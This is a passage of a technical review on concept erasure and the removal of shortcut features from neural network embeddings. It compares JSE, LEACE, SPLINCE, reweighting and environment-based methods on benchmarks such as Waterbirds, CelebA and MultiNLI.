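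In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. Each training set has 4,500 photographs, half of them of blond people. At a rate of 0.9, it includes about 225 blond men and 225 women who are not blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is a pair of exclamation marks ("!!") at the end of the second sentence. Earlier work often used negation words as the shortcut, but a word like "never" can contribute to a contradiction, while the exclamation marks do not. The training set has 50,000 pairs.

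The two networks tested, ResNet-50 and BERT, date from 2015 and 2018. There seem to be no published replications of JSE or applications of it to newer models.

### Results at an agreement rate of 0.9

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |
| No removal | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
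| LEACE | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |

On Waterbirds, JSE beat no removal by 15.4 points in worst-group accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the lead is too large to be due to chance. JSE also had the highest average accuracy of the four methods, 90.4% against 86.7% without removal. The lead disappears at a rate of 0.5, where there is no shortcut to remove. There, all the removal methods and ordinary training scored between 87.3% and 87.6% on the worst group.

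Worst-group accuracy hides which kind of mistake a method makes. Averaging the two groups whose labels match, and the two whose labels differ, brings this out for Waterbirds at 0.9:

| | Labels match | Labels differ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 95.2 | 75.2 | +20 |
| Adversarial removal | 95.5 | 73.8 | +22 |
| JSE | 90.3 | 89.6 | +1 |
| INLP | 75.7 | 91.3 | −16 |
| LEACE | 69.8 | 93.3 | −23 |
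| RLACE | 66.4 | 94.5 | −28 |

A positive gap means that the classifier still uses the background as a shortcut. A negative gap suggests that it treats water as evidence against a waterbird, the same reversal that zero covariance produces in the toy data. JSE is the only removal method with a gap near zero.

With adversarial removal, the background classifier's accuracy fell below 55%, which researchers commonly accept as success. But the final bird classifier still relied on the background about as much as one trained without any removal, so low background accuracy is not enough to show that removal worked.

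INLP does less damage on Waterbirds than on the toy data, where it deleted the only task feature and left a classifier close to chance. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was still 82.0%, probably because a real embedding represents the bird in many directions and some of them remain when INLP stops.

JSE's results are less clean on CelebA. The gap is 7 points at a rate of 0.5, where sex doesn't help to predict hair colour, so the mismatched groups are probably harder for other reasons. The gap grows to about 13 points at 0.9, and some of the increase probably comes from shortcut information that JSE didn't remove.

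### Reweighting the training examples

Concept removal isn't the only way to use the spurious labels. Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with four methods that change how much each training example counts:

- Group-weighted training samples the four groups equally often.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst.
- Subgroup sampling throws away examples until every group is as small as the smallest.
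- Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to examples that a first model misclassified. It needs spurious labels only for the validation set.

To make the comparison fair, they applied each method only to the last layer of a network fine-tuned on the correlated data. Worst-group accuracy in percent was:

| | JSE | Group-weighted | GDRO | Subgroup sampling | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0.9 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 74.9 |
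| Waterbirds, 0.95 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 75.4 | 62.7 |
| CelebA, 0.9 | 74.4 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| CelebA, 0.95 | 71.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 50.2 |
| MultiNLI, 0.9 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 55.2 |
| Toy data, ρ = 0.9 | 80.3 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 72.3 |

Group-weighted training is 3.5 points ahead of JSE on CelebA at a correlation of 0.9 (about two standard errors) and more than 5 points ahead on MultiNLI. JSE has slightly higher average accuracy on CelebA at 0.9, 84.9% against 84.4%. The paper's summary that JSE is comparable or better except at very high correlations, such as 0.95, therefore slightly overstates JSE's results.

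The order reverses on the toy data because of how the correlation arises. Reweighting removes the dependence between the two labels, while JSE tries to remove the spurious feature, so a change in how that feature relates to the task should not affect JSE's classifier.

In the toy data, the log-odds of y_mt are 3z₂, whatever z₁ is. At ρ = 0.9, each matching group holds about 37% of the examples and each mismatched one 13%. Equal group weights therefore make a matching example count 0.13/0.37 = 0.35 times as much as a mismatched one. Where z₁ is large, y_sp is almost always 1, so the examples with y_mt = 1 are the ones that lose weight. The log-odds there become

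3z₂ + ln(0.35) ≈ 3z₂ − 1.05

and where z₁ is very negative they become 3z₂ + 1.05. Reweighting has created a dependence on z₁ that the original data did not have. The group accuracies fit this. At ρ = 0.8, group-weighted training got about 78% in the matching groups and 86% in the mismatched ones.

On the real benchmarks, the same reweighting is almost exactly right. Waterbirds assigns each background according to the bird's label, and the CelebA samples fix the proportions of the four groups. The training and test data therefore differ in how common each group is, but not in what the images within a group look like. Weighting the groups equally turns the training distribution into the test distribution, without requiring orthogonality. In the toy test data, however, ρ is zero, which also changes the features within each group.

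A different approach therefore does better on each kind of test, so the choice for a new application depends on which kind of change is expected. If only the proportions of the groups will change, group weighting is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. If the features are also linked within each group, removing the shortcut has an advantage, provided that JSE's geometric assumptions roughly hold.

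Some forms of reweighting are stronger than equal weights. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) optimises the weights, again with ResNet-50 and BERT. This often improved even the accuracy measure that the weights were not chosen to improve.

Published scores for reweighting can also be much higher than the ones above. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on data with balanced groups. These scores aren't directly comparable with JSE's, because deep feature reweighting also trains on validation examples with group labels, and because Holstege and colleagues made their own versions of the datasets. Their CelebA training set is small, and the spurious concept and the label are as correlated in their validation data as in their training data.

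Group-weighted training ties with JSE on Waterbirds at 0.9 without identifying any subspace, so a good score is not enough to show that JSE found the right directions.

### Why text is harder

Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the contradiction and exclamation-mark features overlap in BERT's embedding, and the reweighting results offer some support for this. Group-weighted training reached 82.7% accuracy on the worst group at a rate of 0.5, but only 68.8% at 0.9. At 0.9 it averaged 91% in the matching groups and 70% in the mismatched ones, so the classifier relied heavily on the exclamation marks even with equal weights. A shortage of data is a less likely cause here than on Waterbirds, because there are 50,000 pairs, of which about 5,000 are mismatched.

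Another possible explanation is that BERT, having seen the training pairs during fine-tuning, learned to place even the mismatched ones on the correct side. A last layer trained on those embeddings could then rely on the shortcut with little increase in training error, but it would still fail on new pairs.

Neither explanation accounts for the whole result, because LEACE and group-weighted training both got more out of BERT than JSE did. A small example shows how overlap could produce this. Let m be +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise, and let p be +1 for a sentence with exclamation marks and −1 otherwise. At an agreement rate of 0.9, with balanced labels, m and p have correlation 0.8. Suppose the embedding is

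z = (m + kp, p)

where k measures the overlap. If JSE deletes the second coordinate, the shortcut stays in the first, and the remaining score is m + kp. LEACE requires zero covariance with p, which forces the score to be a multiple of m − 0.8p whatever k is. LEACE overcorrects by the same amount as before, but that is the smaller error once k exceeds 0.8. Group-weighted training is free to use the ideal weights, (1, −k), which give exactly m.

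Overlap between the spurious and main-task features would explain why LEACE can lose badly on Waterbirds and win on MultiNLI, though the accuracies alone don't confirm it. A BERT model fine-tuned without the shortcut gives a cleaner test of the removal step, because its training didn't encourage merging the two features. Success on such a model would support the overlap explanation, but it wouldn't show that JSE can separate the features in a model that has learned the shortcut, which is where people need it.

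### Looking at what was removed

The toy data allow the most direct check because their true features are known. A perfect deletion would leave z₂ alone as the task direction. The large-sample formula gives a typical tilt of about 2.3° for JSE's directions when ρ = 0.9, so the retained direction should have a correlation of cos 2.3° ≈ 0.999 with z₂ on uncorrelated test data. LEACE leaves z₂ − 0.9z₁, whose correlation with z₂ on the same data is 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74.

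The simulations are a little less favourable to JSE than this calculation. When ρ rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the standard error of JSE's worst-group accuracy over 100 runs tripled, from 0.14 to 0.42 points, while the mean fell by only 1.2 points. A few bad runs among many good ones could produce this pattern. Even a perfect result would not be evidence of how well JSE works on real embeddings, because the toy data satisfy its assumptions by design.

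For Waterbirds, Holstege and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that makes a heat map of the image regions behind a prediction. It suits this problem unusually well. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 divides a standard image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector aⱼ for each cell, and the embedding z is the average of the 49 vectors. Leaving out the offset, a linear classifier with effective weights u therefore has the score

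u·z = (1/49) Σⱼ u·aⱼ

and the heat map displays the separate terms of this sum. If the classifier ignores the background, the terms for the background cells should be close to zero.

These maps cover three random images from each of the four groups, after training at an agreement rate of 0.9. With JSE, the classifier relied on the bird and ignored the background, while the other methods' classifiers used the background. In one example, the classifier trained after INLP mistook a landbird for a waterbird, partly because of the land behind the bird. This agrees with the negative gap in INLP's accuracies.

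The maps are better evidence than accuracy about where a prediction comes from, but there are only twelve images, and the paper gives no numerical score for them. The cells are also coarse, and each aⱼ depends on a much larger part of the image than its own square, so a cell on the bird can carry information about the water around it. The maps also show only what the final classifier uses. Mapping v_sp·aⱼ for a deleted direction v_sp would test more directly what JSE deleted, because a pure background direction should not respond to the bird.

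Another experiment applies the removal methods directly to the pixels of black-and-white CelebA photographs, rather than to a network's embeddings. Each photograph has 2,500 pixels, and the labels agree in 80% of the 8,000 training images. The projection outputs a picture, so people can see what changed. Holstege and colleagues show eight faces after each method and the absolute change in every pixel.

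These pictures provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A direction in pixel space is itself an image, and orthogonal projection subtracts a multiple of it from every photograph, so if a method deletes one direction, all eight difference images show the same pattern at different strengths. The comparison with RLACE is also uneven, because RLACE did not converge on the full images and had to use 500 principal components. The main limitation is that the experiment uses pixels rather than embeddings. A facial feature that is hard to isolate with a linear direction in pixel space can be easy to isolate after fifty layers of processing, or the other way round.

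### When few examples have a spurious label

Most datasets have labels for the main task but not for the spurious concept, and adding them costs money. Holstege and colleagues therefore limited the number of spurious-concept labels to 1,500, 1,000 or 500. JSE estimated the spurious subspace from the labelled examples, removed it from all the embeddings, and trained the final classifier on the full dataset. The reweighting methods could train only on the examples with both labels.

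On Waterbirds, JSE had the highest average accuracy, and its worst-group accuracy was slightly better than that of group-weighted training with 1,000 or 500 labels. On CelebA, group-weighted training and subgroup sampling had better worst-group accuracy than JSE with 1,500 and 1,000 labels, though the results varied a lot between runs. With 500 labels, JSE did better than both.

This is a practical advantage, since a subspace estimated on a few examples can be removed from any number of others, but it doesn't show that the estimated subspace is accurate. At an agreement rate of 0.9, 500 labelled images include only about 50 mismatched ones, and JSE may do better only because its final classifier trains on several times as many images. A fairer baseline would train a background classifier on the 500 labelled images, use it to predict the remaining background labels, and then reweight the full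 dataset.

### Two shortcuts at once

In the CelebA sample with an agreement rate of 0.8 between hair colour and sex, glasses are a second shortcut, because only 18% of people wearing glasses are blond. Holstege and colleagues ran JSE once for sex and once for glasses, then projected out both subspaces.

An implementation has to combine the two sets of directions into one orthogonal basis before projecting. The sex and glasses directions come from separate runs, so they aren't necessarily orthogonal to each other, and deleting one set after the other can put back part of what the first deletion removed.

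Worst-group accuracy in percent depends on which labels define the groups:

| | Groups by hair and sex | Groups by hair and glasses |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| JSE for sex | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| JSE for glasses | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| JSE for both | 78.7 | 69.0 |
| Group-weighted training | 79.4 | 78.7 |

In both columns, removing both concepts gives a higher score than removing neither. For sex, also removing the glasses concept lowers the score only slightly. The glasses column is harder to interpret, because removing both concepts gives a lower score than removing either one alone. The test set has only 30 blond people with glasses, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by 3.3 points, and the standard errors over the five runs are between 2 and 3 points. The differences among the three JSE versions could therefore be noise.

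Group-weighted training, which used eight groups here, did best in the glasses column and about as well as JSE in the other. But each additional binary concept doubles the number of groups, and some soon become tiny or empty. JSE needs only the four groups formed by the task label and one concept at a time, an advantage that could matter more with five or ten shortcuts than with two.

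## Should the shortcut become unpredictable, and is an orthogonal split the best way?

The shortcut has to become unpredictable if the aim is to hide it, even if task performance suffers, but keeping the task features intact matters more if the aim is to stop a classifier from using it. A retrained classifier is affected only by which directions the projection deletes, so the projection doesn't need to be orthogonal.

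### Unpredictable on which data?

Intact bird features help to predict the background wherever birds and backgrounds are correlated, so JSE gives up linear guardedness on data like its training set. Where the correlation is absent, the same features reveal nothing about the background. LEACE does the reverse. The table shows this for toy data with a training correlation of ρ = 0.8. It gives the best accuracy with which a linear classifier can predict y_sp from the remaining embedding, by numerical integration:

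| | Data with ρ = 0.8 | Data with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting z₁ | 74% | 50% |
| After LEACE | 50% | 68% |

LEACE keeps z₂ − 0.8z₁, which is unrelated to z₁ only while the two features are correlated. Without that correlation, the difference has a correlation of −0.62 with z₁ and so contains information about the spurious feature. In simulations, Holstege and colleagues used the transformed embeddings to reconstruct z₁ on uncorrelated test data and found that LEACE had not fully removed it.

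More complex methods face the same conflict. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if an edited embedding contains no information about a concept A, it can keep at most H(X|A) bits about the original embedding X. H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Suppose an embedding encodes exactly the bird type and the background, with balanced labels and an agreement rate of 0.9. Identifying the bird type takes 1 bit, but only 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain once the background is known. Any edit that hides the background completely must therefore lose more than half of the information about the bird type. At an agreement rate of 0.95, the edited embedding can keep at most 0.29 bits.

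### Hiding an attribute or not using it

Guardedness suits cases where other people receive the embeddings and might try to infer the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives the example of a company that shares embeddings with customers but wants to protect the gender or race of the people in the data. If most nurses in the data are women, a customer could infer gender from a profession feature as well as from a gender feature, so both are leaks.

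The requirements are different for a bird classifier that will be used on unfamiliar backgrounds. Nobody is trying to infer the background from its embeddings, so the bird features can stay even though they predict the background, and losing them would do harm.

Attributing a prediction to a concept also requires keeping the task features intact, because damaging them can change a model's predictions even if the model never used the concept. Holstege and colleagues tested this with a "clean" BERT model, fine-tuned only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks. JSE was the only removal method that did not lower the model's accuracy. The other methods lowered it more as the agreement rate rose.

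Fairness can require either, depending on the definition. Demographic parity requires a classifier to predict "surgeon" at the same rate for men and women, which follows if its input is independent of gender. Equal true positive rates require it to recognise the same share of male surgeons as female surgeons. A perfect classifier meets the second standard, even though its predictions reveal something about gender whenever professions differ in gender balance.

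### SPLINCE keeps the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed SPLINCE (SPLICE in the preprint) for people who want linear guardedness with less damage to the task. Write c for Cov(z, y_sp) and m for Cov(z, y_mt). SPLINCE is a linear map P that satisfies two constraints:

Pc = 0 and Pm = m

The first is the condition for linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance with the main-task label, which for a binary label means that the difference between the mean embeddings of waterbirds and landbirds stays exactly the same. Among the maps that satisfy both constraints, SPLINCE is the one that moves the embeddings least in mean squared distance. For embeddings with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the solution is

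P = W⁻¹V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

where W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the data. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span everything perpendicular to Wc. The columns of V do the same for the subspace that contains Wm and every direction perpendicular to both Wc and Wm. The map whitens the embedding, slides it parallel to Wc until it lies in the span of V, and undoes the whitening. Such a projection is called oblique, because it can move points at a slant to the subspace where they end up.

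With two binary labels, the formula reduces to subtracting a multiple of c, as LEACE does:

z → z − [(r·z)/(r·c)] c, where r = Σ⁻¹(c − tm) and t = (cᵀΣ⁻¹m)/(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

This value of t makes r perpendicular to m, so the map leaves m unchanged. Setting t = 0 gives LEACE, so the two methods are the same if the two covariances are perpendicular after whitening.

The solution exists only if c and m are not parallel, since P cannot both delete and keep the same direction. With more than two classes, each covariance spans a subspace, and the two subspaces must share only the zero vector.

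In the toy data, c points along (1, ρ) and m along (ρ, 1). SPLINCE leaves the noise coordinates alone and changes the other two as follows:

(z₁, z₂) → [(z₂ − ρz₁)/(1 − ρ²)] (ρ, 1)

At ρ = 0.8, dividing by 1 − ρ² multiplies the difference by 2.78. The point (1, 1) moves to (0.44, 0.56), but (−1, 1) moves to (4, 5), more than four times its original distance from the origin. SPLINCE moves the training embeddings by a mean squared distance of 4.56, compared with 1.64 for LEACE. At ρ = 0.95 the multiplier is 10.3, and at ρ = 1 there is no solution.

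The stretching results from the second constraint. Examples with y_mt = 1 have a mean of about (0.55, 0.69). LEACE shrinks this mean to (0, 0.25), while SPLINCE keeps it by enlarging the remaining task signal. But the enlarged signal is still z₂ − 0.8z₁, so SPLINCE does not recover the original task feature z₂.

### Projections with the same kernel

SPLINCE and LEACE have the same kernel, so by the theorem mentioned earlier, classifiers retrained after them without regularisation make the same predictions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove this for any training loss with a unique minimum. For a classifier with weights w trained after a projection P, the possible effective weights Pᵀw are exactly the vectors perpendicular to the kernel of P. Two projections with the same kernel therefore allow the same classifiers, and retraining gives the same one. The range of P only affects how large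 w has to be to produce those effective weights.

In the toy data at ρ = 0.8, a classifier retrained after SPLINCE would thus be no more accurate than one retrained after LEACE, and both would be about ten points less accurate on uncorrelated test data than one retrained after JSE. Choosing another range cannot remove this difference, because JSE's advantage comes from its kernel, the direction it deletes. That direction is close to (1, 0), while LEACE and SPLINCE delete (1, 0.8).

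The theorem also applies to JSE's own projection. Replacing it with an oblique projection that has the same kernel would not change the retrained classifier's predictions. Orthogonality therefore matters when JSE estimates the directions, but not when it deletes them.

The choice between an orthogonal and an oblique projection can matter for a classifier that stays frozen. Suppose a background change moves the embedding along (1, 0) and a bird change moves it along (0.26, 0.97). Deleting (1, 0) orthogonally removes the background change but shortens the bird change to (0, 0.97). An oblique projection that also removes (1, 0) could leave the bird change as it was. Estimating the kernel (the removed directions) as in JSE and choosing the range as in SPLINCE might therefore suit models that are impractical to retrain, though neither paper tests this combination.

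### Results with regularisation or a frozen last layer

The range can affect predictions in two common situations: when the classifier is retrained with a penalty on large weights, and when it isn't retrained at all. In the toy data at ρ = 0.8, a classifier needs about one-thirteenth as much squared weight after SPLINCE as after LEACE to produce the same score, so a penalty on squared weights suppresses the task signal less after SPLINCE.

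Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested the first situation on two text datasets. They compared SPLINCE with two other methods that give linear guardedness, LEACE and spectral attribute removal (SAL). For a binary concept, SAL is the mean-difference projection described earlier.

- In Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies, the task was to recognise professors and the concept was gender. They fine-tuned BERT on 75,000 biographies and varied how strongly the two labels were linked.
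- In a collection of English, German and French comments, the task was to recognise toxic comments and the concept was the language. At the strongest link, 1,500 of the 1,666 English comments in the training set were toxic, compared with 83 of 833 in each of the other languages.

When the training correlation was strong, SPLINCE had higher average and worst-group accuracy on both datasets, measured on test data without the correlation. At a link of 0.9 in the biographies, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the task label and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by construction. The differences in accuracy between the methods disappeared as the penalty on large weights approached zero, as the theorem predicts.

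The benefit also disappeared on the full Bias in Bios dataset, which includes all 28 professions and keeps the natural link between profession and gender. After retraining, accuracy was 81.5% with SAL and 81.6% with both LEACE and SPLINCE. The authors suggest that this link is too weak for the choice of projection to matter.

For the frozen case, they used Llama language models and prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They regressed the log-odds of "he" against "she" as the next word on both scores, using test prompts in which the scores were uncorrelated. The table shows how many times the odds of "he" increase when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no reliance on that score:

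| | Stereotype: before | LEACE | SPLINCE | Factual: before | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both methods remove nearly all reliance on stereotypes, and SPLINCE leaves more reliance on factual gender. In the two Llama 2 models, however, SPLINCE raises that reliance well above its original level rather than preserving it. The stereotype values also fall just below 1, so the models are now slightly biased against the stereotype.

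The toy data show a similar effect. Before any removal, a frozen classifier with the score 3z₂ gives an example at (1, 0.5) an 82% probability of y_mt = 1. At ρ = 0.8, this falls to 29% after LEACE and to 8% after SPLINCE. The drop is larger with SPLINCE because it scales up LEACE's positive weight on z₂ and negative weight on z₁ by the same factor. Keeping the covariance on correlated data can therefore make a frozen classifier more confident in its mistakes when the correlation no longer holds.

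The stretching is visible in photographs. When SPLINCE removed smiling from the pixels of CelebA faces while preserving the covariance with wearing glasses, it tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

In WinoBias, a second language task, the model must decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other projections did in two of three Llama models, especially when the answer went against a gender stereotype. But in Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell as SPLINCE was applied to more layers. The SPLINCE paper suggests this may be because the task label covers 40 professions, so SPLINCE must preserve up to 39 directions. On the profession prompts, applying SPLINCE to the last nine layers raised the factual value from 15.7 to 78.2. SPLINCE prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping changes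 to the embedding small, and the distortions may compound from layer to layer.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters do not compare SPLINCE with JSE. Their theorem suggests that SPLINCE would score about the same as LEACE with little or no regularisation, and LEACE was far behind JSE on Waterbirds but ahead of it on MultiNLI. For frozen models, SPLINCE's score can't be inferred from LEACE's in this way, so only a direct test would show whether SPLINCE or JSE does better.

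The damage from erasure depends on the embedding as well as the eraser, so another option is to transform the embedding before erasing anything. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measures how much erasing one concept with LEACE reduces the predictability of another, and trains a transformation to lower this interference. In the toy data, if predictability means the share of variance explained, the interference is ρ², which is 64% at ρ = 0.8. Applying the transformation before existing erasure methods raised worst-group accuracy by 21.9 points on average, while the erased concept remained about as detectable as without the transformation.

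### Nonlinear classifiers

Linear guardedness also hides a concept only weakly. *LEACE* defines it for losses that are convex functions of a linear score, so the definition doesn't cover the accuracy of a simple threshold rule. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for land images, but is −1 for 90% of water images and 9 for the other 10%. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the coordinate is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "water if below −0.5" correctly classifies every land image and 90% of water images.

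In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove that a two-class classifier trained on guarded embeddings cannot leak a binary concept through its predictions if guardedness also holds against thresholded linear classifiers, but a classifier with more classes can. Suppose men's embeddings lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women's near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both genders have a mean of zero. But if each of the four clusters is a different profession, an ordinary linear classifier for profession can identify the cluster, and its prediction reveals the gender.

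Stronger methods try to make the whole distribution of embeddings the same for every value of the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with an orthogonal projection called LEOPARD. They measure the difference between two classes by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are independent projected embeddings from one class, b and b′ come from the other, and k is a similarity that decreases with distance. LEOPARD uses a Gaussian similarity, so this quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It searches for the projection of a chosen rank that minimizes the quantity. Its best version first removes the difference in means with an orthogonal form of LEACE.

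On Bias in Bios, with embeddings from a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned, LEOPARD lowered the accuracy of a nonlinear gender classifier from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the 28 professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. The projection kept only 150 of 768 dimensions. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid gender about as well but left profession accuracy at 51.4% and 55.6%. On tweets, where the task was sentiment and the concept was race as inferred from dialect, the earlier methods hid race better than LEOPARD and kept sentiment accuracy higher.

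LEOPARD uses no task labels, and a stricter test for the concept does not protect task information. In the toy data, z₂ − ρz₁ is completely independent of z₁, so deleting the direction (1, ρ) already prevents even nonlinear classifiers from detecting the concept. LEOPARD could therefore delete the same direction as LEACE, with the same loss of accuracy after retraining.

The method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) can use task labels. It trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce the embedding's dependence on the concept while keeping its dependence on the task. On frozen BERT embeddings, it reduced concept prediction to roughly chance level, while the best earlier method they tested left it 8 to 12 points above chance, depending on the dataset. They also skewed the labels in the tweet data, for example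 by making 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets African-American English. Erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more as the skew increased. They blame biased estimates of the dependence, but the conflict between hiding the concept and keeping the task would produce the same pattern even with perfect estimates.

The newest of these methods preserves more task accuracy without using task labels. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce an embedding that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that embedding plus the concept label. On BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios, profession accuracy was about 74% when a gender classifier's accuracy had fallen to about 56%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with the method of Akbari and colleagues was about 61% with task labels and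 56% without.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new embedding is fully independent of the concept, it keeps at least as much information about the original embedding as any other concept-independent embedding computed from the original. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, and they acknowledge that full erasure and full preservation are otherwise incompatible. For example, if the concept in the toy data is z₁ itself, an encoder could output z₂ − ρz₁, and the decoder could add ρz₁ back to recover z₂ exactly. This meets both requirements, but a task classifier that receives only the encoder's output still lacks the original task feature.

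## Can the shortcut directions be found with other tests or other data?

Yes, but every substitute for the spurious label requires its own assumption. JSE needs both y_mt and y_sp for each example it uses to estimate the subspaces, and most datasets have only y_mt. Researchers have replaced y_sp with text descriptions, data from several environments, or the changes in a network's weights during training. Others have kept the concept labels and used them to check many candidate shortcuts at once.

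### Comparing environments

An environment is a setting where data was collected, such as one hospital or one camera site. A direction counts as spurious if its relation to the bird label changes between environments. This test needs a bird label and a record of the environment for each image, but no background label.

Suppose an embedding has one number for the background and one for the bird. If waterbird embeddings average (1.5, 1) at a coastal site and (0.5, 1) in a park, the difference between the means is (1, 0), which is the background direction.

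Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, built a method called ISR-Mean on this idea. In their model, an embedding is z = Ac + Bs, where c contains the task features, s contains the spurious features, and A and B are fixed matrices. Within a class, c has the same mean m in every environment, while the mean μ_e of s depends on the environment e. The class mean in environment e is Am + Bμ_e, so the difference between two environments is

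B(μ_e − μ_e′)

and the task features cancel. ISR-Mean applies principal component analysis to the class means, deletes the directions in which they vary, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. With d_s spurious dimensions it needs at least d_s + 1 environments, because E means have at most E − 1 independent differences.

A second version, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance matrices of one class in two environments. If only the variance of the spurious features changes, the difference between the matrices is a multiple of BBᵀ, so two environments are enough. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of environments ISR-Mean needs to about d_s/k + 1, where d_s is the number of spurious dimensions and k is the number of classes. With ten spurious dimensions and five classes, that is 3 environments instead of 11.

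Neither version of ISR needs A and B to be perpendicular, because deleting the directions in B leaves an embedding that depends only on c, whatever the angle between them. JSE needs them to be perpendicular because it works from classifier weights, which can differ from the directions in which a feature moves the embedding. ISR instead assumes that a class looks the same everywhere apart from the shortcut. If the coast had mostly gulls and the park mostly ducks, the difference in means would include bird features, and ISR-Mean would delete them.

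The guarantees also assume unlimited data. In a finite sample no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the user has to decide how many directions to delete. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the embeddings of trained networks:

| | No removal | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
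| MultiNLI, BERT | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 53.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |

The two "environments" in Waterbirds were water and land, so these gains don't show that environments can replace background labels. ISR-Mean compared birds of the same class on the two backgrounds. This suits Waterbirds because its makers chose each background by the bird's class alone. In the toy data, the same comparison would give a tilted direction because z₁ and z₂ remain correlated among examples with the same y_mt.

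The experiments show that ISR can work with fewer labels. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% accuracy on the worst group when only a random 10% of the training images had background labels. That 10% is about 480 images, of which only five or six would show a waterbird on land.

### How much the environments must differ

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the limits of this approach. It splits a d-dimensional space into a k-dimensional invariant subspace and an orthogonal spurious subspace with the other d − k dimensions. The label's distribution given the invariant features is the same in every environment, while the distribution of the spurious features given the invariant ones differs between at least two environments. The spurious subspace includes every direction orthogonal to the invariant one, whereas JSE leaves some directions unassigned.

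Their separation parameter γ measures how much the environments differ:

γ² = E[ maxⱼ (maxₑ μₑⱼ(x) − minₑ μₑⱼ(x))² ]

Here μₑⱼ(x) is the mean of spurious coordinate j in environment e among examples with invariant features x, and the expectation is over x. In the main model, the label has a numerical value Y, and each spurious coordinate is a multiple of Y plus noise. If a coordinate rises by 0.9 per unit of Y in one environment and by 0.3 in another, and no other coordinate differs more, then γ = 0.6.

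When γ = 0 in this model, all environments have the same distribution of features and labels. Every subspace then has the same relation to the label everywhere, so no amount of data can identify the invariant one. For example, photographs from ten sites would not help if 95% of waterbirds were on water at every site. JSE could still use these photographs if their backgrounds were labeled, because the background labels supply the information that differences between sites would otherwise provide.

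A positive γ isn't sufficient either, because one spurious coordinate may change a lot while the others stay fixed and therefore look invariant. Zhou and colleagues prove that the invariant subspace is identifiable, apart from exceptional coincidences, if the differences between environments span the whole spurious subspace. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, the same number that ISR-Mean requires.

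If the environments do differ enough, and some regularity conditions hold, the best possible estimator has an expected squared error proportional to

k(d − k) / (n|E|)

where n is the number of examples per environment and |E| is the number of environments. The numerator counts the free parameters of a k-dimensional subspace. The error is the squared distance between the true and estimated projection matrices, which equals twice the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the two subspaces.

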